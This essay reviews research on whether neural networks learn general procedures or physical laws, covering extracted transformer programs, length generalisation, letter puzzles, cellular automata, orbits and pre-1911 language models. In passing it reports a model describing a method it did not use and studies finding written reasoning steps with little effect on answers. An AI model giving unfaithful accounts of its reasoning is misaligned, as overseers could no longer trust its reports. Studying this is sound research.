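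In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized models place numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks size, and add them using a version of the clock algorithm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit.

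Partial rules like these can combine into an exact procedure. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. This works for every pair of two-digit numbers as long as the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers and the last digit is right. For longer numbers, the model would also need a way to find the digits in between. A collection of heuristics can therefore amount to recovery over a limited range, but researchers have to test it on the whole range to find out whether it does.

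When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had found the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Claude stated a correct program for addition but had used a different one, so explicit recovery is not evidence of mechanistic recovery.

### Reading code out of the weights

Tracing a procedure by hand takes a lot of work, even in a one-layer network. In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues introduced Transformer Programs, a restricted kind of transformer that researchers can convert directly into Python code. Each value is a separate named variable, attention follows an explicit matching rule, and the feed-forward layers act as lookup tables. The network can at first mix several options at each point, such as which variable to read, but training gradually narrows each mixture to a single option.

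Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aim for shorter programs with a related design, the Discrete Transformer. Its attention heads only copy single numbers from one position to another, and tiny networks with two inputs do the arithmetic. After training, the researchers test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous number". They then search for a formula that matches each tiny network. For the task of deciding whether the last two bits differ, the result simplifies to

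yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise.

The extracted code had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Its accuracy was 0.67 on division by 3 and 0.02 on a task about motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the benchmark suited the method. They measured accuracy on test sets, which can miss rare errors.

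In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) looked for such errors in Transformer Programs. One program had to report how often each value occurs in a list of up to seven values. It scored 100% on its test sample, but a formal verifier, which searches for any input where the output violates the task's definition, found that the program answered 6 instead of 7 when given seven copies of 4.

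The code counted the seven 4s correctly but could not output 7, because its list of possible answers ended at 6. No training example had required a 7. The counting method was general even though the range of outputs was not, whereas a lookup table gives right answers without a general method.

Some failures had causes other than missing labels. Lee and colleagues tested another program of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs, and it got 42 wrong. In each of those inputs, some value occurred six or seven times, and the program could already answer 6. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would include none of the 42 nearly 80% of the time.

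Code that runs can still be hard to understand. One program, which had to list values from most to least frequent, had 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes but not the whole algorithm. In one case, the program counted correctly but then weighted the count in a way that favoured the wrong answer.

Converting a network into code can also lose accuracy. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it got 14.2% right. The network had relied on mixtures of options that the code couldn't reproduce. Success with these restricted designs therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary transformer contains a short, extractable program.

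### When training found a general procedure

Nanda and colleagues' network had not generalised after 40,000 passes through the training data when it was trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs modulo 113. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and with 60% or more it generalised without a delay. The share and the number of examples needed both depended on the modulus. For a modulus of 401, 20% of the pairs was enough. About 16,000 examples were too few for 401, though fewer than 4,000 were enough for 113.

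The networks also needed some form of regularisation, a pressure against complicated or fragile solutions, to learn the general procedure. Without weight decay or a substitute, the network for modulus 113 never developed the circles. For modulus 53, the usual weight decay wasn't enough, but five times as much was. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising a small table incurs little penalty, so weight decay has to be stronger before training favours the general procedure.

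Adding rare cases to the training data sometimes helped. Lee and colleagues retrained the counting program with more lists in which one value occurs six or seven times, and all five new networks were right on all 335,922 inputs. The next table gives their best results on several tasks, as the share of complete answers that were right.

| Task | Original training | Changed training | Errors found after the change |
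|---|---:|---:|---|
| Counting each value | 100% | 100% | None in 335,922 inputs |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | None in 19,530 inputs |
| Ranking by frequency | 16.5% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Addition | 2.7% | 76.3% | Yes, such as 19 + 22 = 31 |

The sorting result is less reliable than it looks, since only one of about 30 retraining runs produced a fully correct network. For the last two tasks, Lee and colleagues changed more than the examples, so better coverage alone doesn't explain the gains.

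Balanced data can also make learning harder. Charton and Narayanan gave each length of the first Collatz loop an equal share of the training examples. Accuracy in base 24 rose from 99.7% to a rounded 100%, but in odd bases it fell to almost zero. They suggest that the odd-base networks need the natural distribution, in which short loops are by far the most common. The easy cases may get learning started, as they did for the larger pseudorandom generators.

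The architecture influences which of several equivalent procedures a network learns. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic units from a network that finds the larger of two numbers, it learned to copy the larger one directly instead of computing it. In another task, which models a spring, the network usually learned the rule

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When the researchers hid the two previous outputs from it, it found

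yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

instead. Writing out yₜ₋₁ in the first rule gives the second, so from matching starting values the two produce exactly the same sequence. No amount of output data could determine which of them had generated it.

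## What happens beyond the training distribution

Unlike the two rules for the spring, most procedures that fit the same training data give different answers on some other inputs, so experimenters can test a network on those inputs. How much a success proves depends on how the inputs differ from the training data.

### Four ways for an input to be new

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a set of letter puzzles that makes the differences easy to see. The operation F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The operation F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Suppose a network trains only on four-letter strings and always has to apply F1 and then F2. A test could then use

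- a string that training happened to leave out, which is an unseen example of a familiar kind,
- F1 applied twice, which is a new combination of known parts,
- the five-letter string APPLE, which is a longer input, or
- a new operation F3 that reverses the string, which is a rule never shown.

Many of the successes described so far involve unseen examples of a familiar kind, such as the held-out half of the problems in modular division. These successes show that the network did more than memorize the training answers, but it may still have learned a procedure that works only on problems of that kind. At the other extreme, a network trained from scratch cannot know what the label F3 means if its training data doesn't show it. It would fail because it had insufficient data, as would any other learner.

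In a synthetic task, "outside the training distribution" has a definite meaning, because the experimenters wrote the code that generates the data and can calculate the probability of any input. The phrase is much harder to apply to a language model trained on web text. Developers rarely publish the training data, and even a complete copy wouldn't resolve the difficulty, since almost any long prompt is new as an exact string. For example, there are about 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly absent from the web, though worked additions of other 40-digit numbers may well be there. Whether adding the chosen pair counts as a new problem depends on which differences we ignore. Private test puzzles, such as those in ARC-AGI, guard against memorised answers but don't remove this ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues worked around it by fine-tuning language models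 on their own puzzles, after checking that the models initially answered them at random.

They measure the gap between training and test data by the total variation distance Δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. If no loss can exceed B, they show that

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error.

This is only an upper limit, though they present it as a theoretical foundation for the view that a larger gap means worse performance. When the test inputs never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it rules out no possible loss. For a network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, Δ is 1 whether the test strings have 51 symbols or 5,000. To predict success or failure, we need to know what kind of procedure the network is likely to have learned.

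### Which programs extend to longer inputs

A one-line program can copy a string of any length. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to copy strings. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly when every symbol was different, but they failed on strings longer than those in training when the strings contained only two different symbols.

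When the symbols in a string are all distinct, the network can find its place by content. In the string a c d b, after copying c, it looks for the earlier c and outputs the symbol after it, d. Researchers call an attention circuit that does this an induction head. This method fails on a string like a b a a b, where one a is followed by another a and two are followed by b, so knowing that the last copied symbol was a doesn't determine the next one. The network has to find the right symbol by position instead. In a string of n symbols followed by a separator, each symbol is n + 1 places before its copy, so a network trained on at most 50 symbols has never had to look back the 61 places that a 60-symbol string requires.

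Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with RASP, a programming language designed around the operations of a transformer. A RASP program can apply a function to each token separately or collect information from earlier tokens, as an attention head does, but it has no loops or branches. Their restricted version, RASP-L, keeps only what they expect transformers to learn easily. It limits numbers to eight bits. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not halve a position or subtract one position from another.

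They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do it.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but goes wrong elsewhere.

In a simple model, transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their data. This preference for short programs differs from Solomonoff's by more than a constant because RASP-L isn't a universal language. A single line of Python may become a long program in RASP-L or have no equivalent at all.

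A counting task illustrates how generalisation can depend on the diversity of the training data. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the network has to write 2 3 4 5 and stop. Networks trained on sequences of every length up to 50 were nearly perfect at length 100. Networks trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalise. We would expect this if they had learned to stop after a fixed number of tokens, a rule that fits the single-length data but not the varied data.

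On ordinary addition and parity, accuracy fell to chance once inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training. Zhou and colleagues then changed the format so that a short RASP-L program existed. They put matching letters in front of the digits, turning 54 + 37 into a5b4 + a3b7. The network could then find the digits to add by matching letters, as it does when copying distinct symbols. They also had it write the answer backwards, as b1a9, so that it reached the carries in the order people work them out. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. With the answer in the usual order, networks still failed on long carries until the training data contained many of them. Networks also learned parity at greater lengths when they received similar letters and wrote down a running answer.

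These format changes are better evidence for the conjecture than the original list of easy and hard tasks. Finding a short program can take ingenuity, so it is easy to explain a known failure by saying that none exists. It is harder to predict which format change will turn a failure into a success. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the inference that a task is easy to learn if a short program solves it. Large networks with random starting weights are likely to mix many computations together, so they may take a long time to find the useful one. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the existence of a short RASP-L program predicts behaviour, not that the weights carry it out.

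*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes part of the conjecture and proves it for an ideal learner. The learner sees the right outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that match those outputs exactly and have room for n tokens, it picks one that is close to the simplest. Simplicity here depends on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. For tasks in a certain class, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n, once n is large enough.

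The proof is by elimination. The simplicity measure leaves only a finite number of candidate algorithms, and the data rule out any that makes a mistake at some length. Once all the faulty algorithms are ruled out, any remaining choice is correct at every length.

For tasks in the class, a head can use position only by looking a fixed distance back or by following a repeating pattern, such as every third token. Otherwise it has to find tokens by their content. Huang and colleagues prove that with these limits, when each half of an input has N symbols, a summary of the first half in C log₂ N bits is enough to compute everything that happens in the second, where C is fixed for the task. But copying a random string of N bits requires all N bits, so C would have to be at least 100 for a string of 1,000 bits and about 50,000 for a million bits. No fixed C is large enough for every length, so copying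 arbitrary strings is outside the class, and so is adding numbers of arbitrary length.

Their experiments agree closely with this division. They trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. For 13 of the languages, they could write a program within the class, and the transformers generalized to the longer strings. For the other four, they proved that no such program exists, and the transformers failed to generalize.

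Tasks that look almost the same can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Checking that a string of only a's has an even length is inside the class, because odd and even positions alternate. If the string may also contain b's, checking for an even number of a's is the parity problem, which is outside the class. Transformers also failed to check that the last symbol other than e is a b in strings of a, b and e, though a program with one bit of memory can do this. LSTMs, recurrent networks that predate transformers, did well on all 17 languages, so the data alone can't explain the transformers' failures.

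The theorem describes an ideal learner, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee a perfect fit or choose the simplest solution. Huang and colleagues also give no figure for how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) looks for bounds on that length. Huang and colleagues chose each network's settings by its performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so their experiments were not completely blind to length.

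If transformers generalize poorly because they lack a loop, one remedy is to build one in. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. Copying, parity and addition all have solutions of this form, and the looped networks generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives tested. However, the designers supplied part of the program's structure, as they do with written intermediate steps.

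### A rule with one entry missing

Longer test strings still follow a rule the network was trained on. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) instead removed part of the rule from the training data.

The task uses a cellular automaton like those in Finzi and colleagues' experiments, with a row of 101 cells. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry, such as 111 → 1, by excluding from the loss every cell updated from that pattern. A two-layer transformer therefore never received the right answer for that pattern directly.

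Similarity to the other patterns points to the wrong answer. The patterns 110, 101 and 011 each differ from 111 in one cell, and they all give 0. The three patterns that differ in two cells give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. Suppose each known pattern votes for its own output, with weight w₁, w₂ or w₃ according to its distance, and closer patterns never count for less. The votes for the right answer minus the votes against it come to

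3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃,

which is never positive. Gray proves similar results for Gaussian processes, random forests and several other standard methods. This is a sharper test of Chollet's claim about interpolation than an unseen modulus, where it is hard to say what the nearest examples would predict.

Gray compared three ways of training. In soft unrolling, the network predicts four steps in a row, and the probabilities it predicts for one step become its input for the next, so gradients flow back through all four steps. Hard unrolling rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before passing it on and uses an approximate gradient for the rounding step. Without unrolling, the network predicts a single step. The direct comparison used rule D, which has 32 entries because each cell depends on five cells, including itself.

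| Rule and entries hidden | Training | Mean accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rule D, 8 of 32 | Soft unrolling | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, 8 of 32 | Hard unrolling | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, 8 of 32 | No unrolling | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 150, 1 of 8 | Soft, 50 passes through the data | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, 1 of 8 | Soft, 220 passes | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |

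Always giving the most common hidden output would score 62.5% on rule D, so the networks without unrolling had learned almost nothing about the hidden entries. The longer runs on rule 150 covered only the six patterns that had never succeeded in the shorter runs. Results there were mostly all or nothing, and accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible entries passed about 85%.

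One objection is that the later steps indirectly supervise the missing entry. If the network outputs 0 for 111, the error spreads to neighbouring cells at the next step, and the loss includes most of those cells. Gray accepts this and treats it as the mechanism, since the experiment tested whether a transformer could find the information available in the later steps. To measure how much those steps reveal, Gray wrote the hidden cells as unknowns in a set of linear equations modulo 2. One step gave no equations, but two steps gave about 31 equations for 12 or 13 unknowns, which was enough to solve every sample.

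That is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the claim in the title. With unrolling, a wrong entry raises the training loss, so the network is still fitting its data. Without unrolling, the loss doesn't depend on the hidden entries, and the networks did no better than a constant guess, as one would expect. The experiment shows that a transformer can work out an unseen entry from its effects on the training data, but not that it can work out an entry that has no such effects.

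When Gray hid the entries only at the first step and scored them directly afterwards, accuracy on rule D was 99.3%, so indirect evidence worked nearly as well as direct evidence. A random forest with the same starting rows and visible answers reached 100% on the visible entries of rule 150 but less than 1% on the two hidden entries tested. However, the forest predicts each later cell directly from the first row and can't apply one rule repeatedly. A convolutional network, which applies the same local rule everywhere by design, scored 100%. Reusing one rule across steps therefore seems to matter more than anything special about transformers.

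The proof that similarity fails covers only rule 150, but the comparison of training methods uses rule D. Gray partly fills this gap by testing rule 30, another three-cell rule. On the six entries where the three nearest patterns give the wrong answer, hard unrolling succeeded in 10 of 60 runs.

It is less clear whether the network recovered the formula or only completed the table. A table with eight entries is about the same size as the formula, and gradients from later steps could fill in its last entry. Gray fitted a polynomial to the network's outputs and found the large interaction terms that the formula requires, but a polynomial with eight coefficients can match any rule on eight possible patterns exactly. One neuron is more suggestive of the formula, because it was active for odd patterns and inactive for even ones. However, the interventions reported for this task acted on whole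 layers and would not distinguish a stored table from a calculation.

### New combinations and chains of thought

The claim that transformers can't combine known steps in new ways goes back at least to *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. They argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching them to pieces of computation seen in training, without learning a systematic method. Networks that count to twice their training length are evidence against the broadest version of that claim, but counting further doesn't test whether they can combine known steps in new ways.

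Zhao and colleagues trained networks of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on their letter puzzles, teaching them to write the intermediate string before the answer. The networks were always right on familiar combinations. The next table shows their results on new ones.

| Combinations in training | Test | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
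| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

Applying F1 twice to APPL should give NCCY and then APPL again. The networks produced NCCY but then applied F2, following the nearest pattern from training, F1 then F2, which gives CCYN. In the last two rows, they applied the operations in the order used in training. The answer was still right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. When F1 was replaced with reversal, for which the order matters, the networks no longer gave the right answers.

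This is a failure to recover the program, since reading each label and applying its operation would have solved every training problem and the new ones. But the training data also allowed a shortcut. In the first row of the table, F1 is always followed by F2 in training, so a network can ignore the second label whenever the first is F1. The second row has the same flaw with F2. Zhou and colleagues' diversity condition predicts trouble generalizing in such cases.

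Some of the other tests were even harder. Networks trained only on F1 had to apply F2, whose meaning they had no way to learn. Networks trained only on strings of four letters failed completely on strings of three or five, often adding or removing letters to make four. The counting networks had also failed to generalise from a single length. When Zhao and colleagues varied the effective length of the training text, their networks did better on new lengths.

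There is also a proof that success falls exponentially as a puzzle contains more unfamiliar parts. But the proof assumes that every unfamiliar part multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which amounts to assuming the exponential fall.

With a small amount of further training, the networks quickly learned a new combination of operations, even though examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the additional data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that networks depend on having seen similar patterns. It also suggests the networks had already learned most of what they needed, because so few examples could hardly have taught them both operations from scratch.

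Gray's second experiment used a much wider range of combinations, built from seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as AND, XOR and shifting the binary digits. Each network trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and had to identify and apply the missing pair. The network received numbers from which it could infer the two operations, and it wrote out the calculation and the operations' names. Accuracy averaged 41.8% across all 49 choices of the missing pair and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. The best of the similarity-based methods averaged 4.3%.

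On the four pairs that Gray examined in detail, accuracy fell by about two fifths to four fifths when the network wrote only the names and no intermediate numbers. For XOR followed by OR, it fell from 73.2% to 29.1%. A non-neural method estimated a table for each operation from the training examples and then tried every pair. It scored over 99% on the seven missing pairs for which Gray lists results, so the examples contained enough information to solve those pairs, and the network used only part of it.

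The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare their scores directly. Still, a network trained on 48 of 49 pairs has far less opportunity to ignore a label than one trained on three of four, which may explain much of the gap.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two general-purpose language models on the letter puzzles. Both were perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) was right 8.52% of the time and Qwen3 (14 billion) 0.01%. After fine-tuning on puzzles with two operations, both models failed almost every puzzle with one or three operations. A lack of ability doesn't easily explain the failures on shorter puzzles. The narrow fine-tuning may have taught the models to produce two operations whatever the prompt asked for.

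The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that whether chain-of-thought reasoning is "really" reasoning is the least interesting question to ask about it. He also thinks reasoning probably requires language, which letter puzzles leave out. The first objection applies more to the title of the paper he criticizes than to its measurements, since whether a network can apply F1 twice doesn't depend on a definition of reasoning. The second is a good reason not to extend the result to ordinary prompts without further tests.

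Another possible objection is that the models tested were too small. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, found that chains of thought helped much more with deductive problems in models above about 1.6 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues' largest networks exceed that size and failed in the same way as the small ones. But Hsiao and Dutta studied models trained on ordinary text, and a 3-billion-parameter network trained only on letter puzzles isn't comparable to them. Llama 3 and Qwen3-14B are more comparable, but both are far behind the leading models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

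Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues, apparently about an earlier Apple paper on puzzle-solving, that individual failures can't prove that models lack the ability to reason. Likewise, the letter puzzles show that a network can write correct steps without having learned a method for combining them, but they don't rule out that some transformers learn such a method.

The mismatch between steps and answers also appears in larger models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, that tested leading open-source reasoning models. Between 30% and 60% of the models' written steps had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics problems, and removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. A model can therefore write out a general method without using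 it to reach the answer, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1.

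## Whether models find the laws behind their data

Misra's main example is relativity, which he thinks a model trained only to predict could not have discovered. Planetary orbits provide a simpler version of this test. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned Kepler's description, Newton's law or neither.

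In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues had already shown that a network can predict well with a poor model of the world. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes contained impossible streets, and they often failed when they had to take detours.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then studied gravity by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The network received the planets' coordinates at regular intervals, each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and predicted the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

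To find out what the network had learned, they built a test called an inductive-bias probe. When a network learns from a few examples, its answers for other inputs depend on which inputs it treats as similar. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should treat two moments as similar when the masses, relative positions and velocities are similar. These quantities make up the state. The probe has five steps:

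1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned.
2. Make many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs and record which inputs get similar answers.
5. Compare the results with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

The easiest example of the probe is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. Each dataset labels the five positions 0 or 1 at random. A copy of the model that uses the walker's position will give these two sequences the same answer in every dataset, and will give sequences that end at different positions different answers about half the time. Vafa and colleagues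 score both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Their transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The orbit test used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and the right answer was a random weighted sum of the quantities in the state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force itself. When they gave it 1% of the true force vectors for our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Symbolic regression produced a different formula for each of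 five samples of predictions, and none was the true law.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance at all. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found the true law all five times.

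The search returned a different formula for each of the five samples, most likely because no short formula fits the network's predictions well. Vafa and colleagues say that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but all five samples are random selections from the predictions of one trained network, which computes a single function. The formulas are good evidence that the network didn't learn Newton's law of force, but we can't infer much from them about what it learned instead.

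The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from a light planet's path around a heavy sun. The oracle was given the masses, while the network had to infer their effect from two labelled points in each test system. Two results reduce this concern. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be inferred from the two orbits together, and the search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

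A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the state. On the board game Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained one with 0.71 and 0.84. Yet after both learned to judge which colour had more pieces, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The probe seems to measure which features a network uses most readily on a new task, and the network may contain others. In Othello, the copies tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which matter most directly for next-token prediction.

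Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Each prompt listed a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that they were forces. Within one solar system, the strength of the force on a planet is proportional to 1/r², so one value determines all the others. In their sample prompt, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when r² is about 728, so it must be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ when r² is 656.5. Most of the models' answers were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three.

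### The program that produced the orbits

The network's failure to learn forces is not necessarily a failure to recover the generating program. To create the orbits, Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets and solved Kepler's equation,

M = E − e sin E,

where e measures how elongated the ellipse is, M grows steadily with time, and E gives the planet's place on the ellipse. This calculation never computes a force. For a single planet and a fixed sun, it gives the same positions as Newton's law, so orbits of this kind can't show which of the two produced them. A network that fits an ellipse and moves the planet along it correctly would have recovered an equivalent general procedure.

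The two accounts differ when planets pull on each other or when the question is about something other than orbits. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Newton's law, unlike a fixed ellipse, could explain why Uranus strayed from its expected path. The force test goes beyond orbits, so it measures whether the network learned a law that extends to new tasks.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure and changed three things.

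Liu and colleagues first changed the coordinates, giving the network ordinary decimal numbers instead of dividing each axis into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each. With separate tokens, the network starts with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that its token vectors formed only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't compute distances or forces. More data or fewer bins improved the map. In a simpler test with sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality.

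Decimal numbers caused another problem. When the network predicted from its own predictions, small errors grew, and some planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the earlier positions during training to teach the network to tolerate errors. It then predicted orbits better than networks with binned coordinates at every training set size they tried.

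The network represented forces precisely only after the third change, which limited it to the last two positions. The next table shows how well a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, reproduced the force and the shape of the ellipse. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
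| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The noise and the decimal coordinates contain no information about gravity, and would suit many kinds of motion. The window of two positions is a stronger hint. Newton's law determines acceleration, so for short time steps the next position is approximately

next = 2 × (last) − (second-last) + (time step)² × acceleration.

Suppose a planet circles a sun at distance 1, where the sun's gravity gives it an acceleration of 1, and a network receives the planet's position every 0.2 units of time. The last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without gravity, the planet would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199), but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.04 towards the sun, which is the acceleration multiplied by 0.2².

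Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the answer had this form. They didn't supply the inverse-square law, though, and the short window still allowed the other method, since two positions and the time between them generally also determine the ellipse when the sun's mass is fixed. Two positions would not be enough for the original data, where the sun's mass varied between systems, because at least a third position is needed to determine how strongly a particular sun pulls.

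The high score for the force is also less impressive than it looks. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. Any network that stores the last two positions and accurately predicts the next will therefore contain something close to the force, whether or not it uses the force to make predictions. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so finding it in the network is more informative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network doesn't output Newton's equations and that a probe can only find what researchers already know to look for. They expect the force-based network to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but call this speculation.

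The error column supports part of Misra's argument. Someone who chose between these networks by their predictions would keep the one with the longer window, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. In this experiment, choosing the better predictor therefore favors Kepler over Newton, though an ellipse is still a short and correct law for these orbits. Other researchers have recovered Newton's law of gravitation by building more physics into the network. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that did so from orbital data, using a graph neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

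### Models that have never read about relativity

Like Misra, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. The blogger Simon Willison notes that the developers of talkie, a language model trained on old text, list this question among their research aims.

Several such models exist. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* page describes one with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. Its training text covers Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. That text runs to the end of 1930 and includes relativity, so talkie can only be used to test whether a model can make later discoveries. After talkie's release in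 April 2026, The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) still presented whether a model could derive general relativity as an open question.

Later physics is hard to keep out of the training data. Scanned books can be misdated or contain modern prefaces or editors' notes. Relativity can be stated in a few lines, and even a 500-token page is only one part in 80 million of GPT-1905's training text. The standard version of GPT-1900, a sister model, includes some later text, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* page. Its developers trained a separate version on filtered text, with a last stage of reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. Later stages of training can also introduce modern ideas. Talkie's developers used a language model to judge its chat version's answers, and a modern judge may reward such ideas.

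Special relativity is a poor target for this test because Lorentz had published the theory's central equations by 1904, and a model trained on text up to 1905 might repeat them. General relativity is a clearer target. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory of 1915 gives about 1.75, and astronomers first measured the effect in 1919. If a model trained only on text from before 1911 derived the larger figure from equations that also explained the known drift in Mercury's orbit, it would be very unlikely to be repeating old text.

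The examiners would still have to avoid helping the model. Stating in the prompt that every observer measures the same speed of light would reveal one of Einstein's postulates. If someone who knows the theory reads 1,000 answers and picks the most promising, that choice alone can supply up to 10 bits of information.

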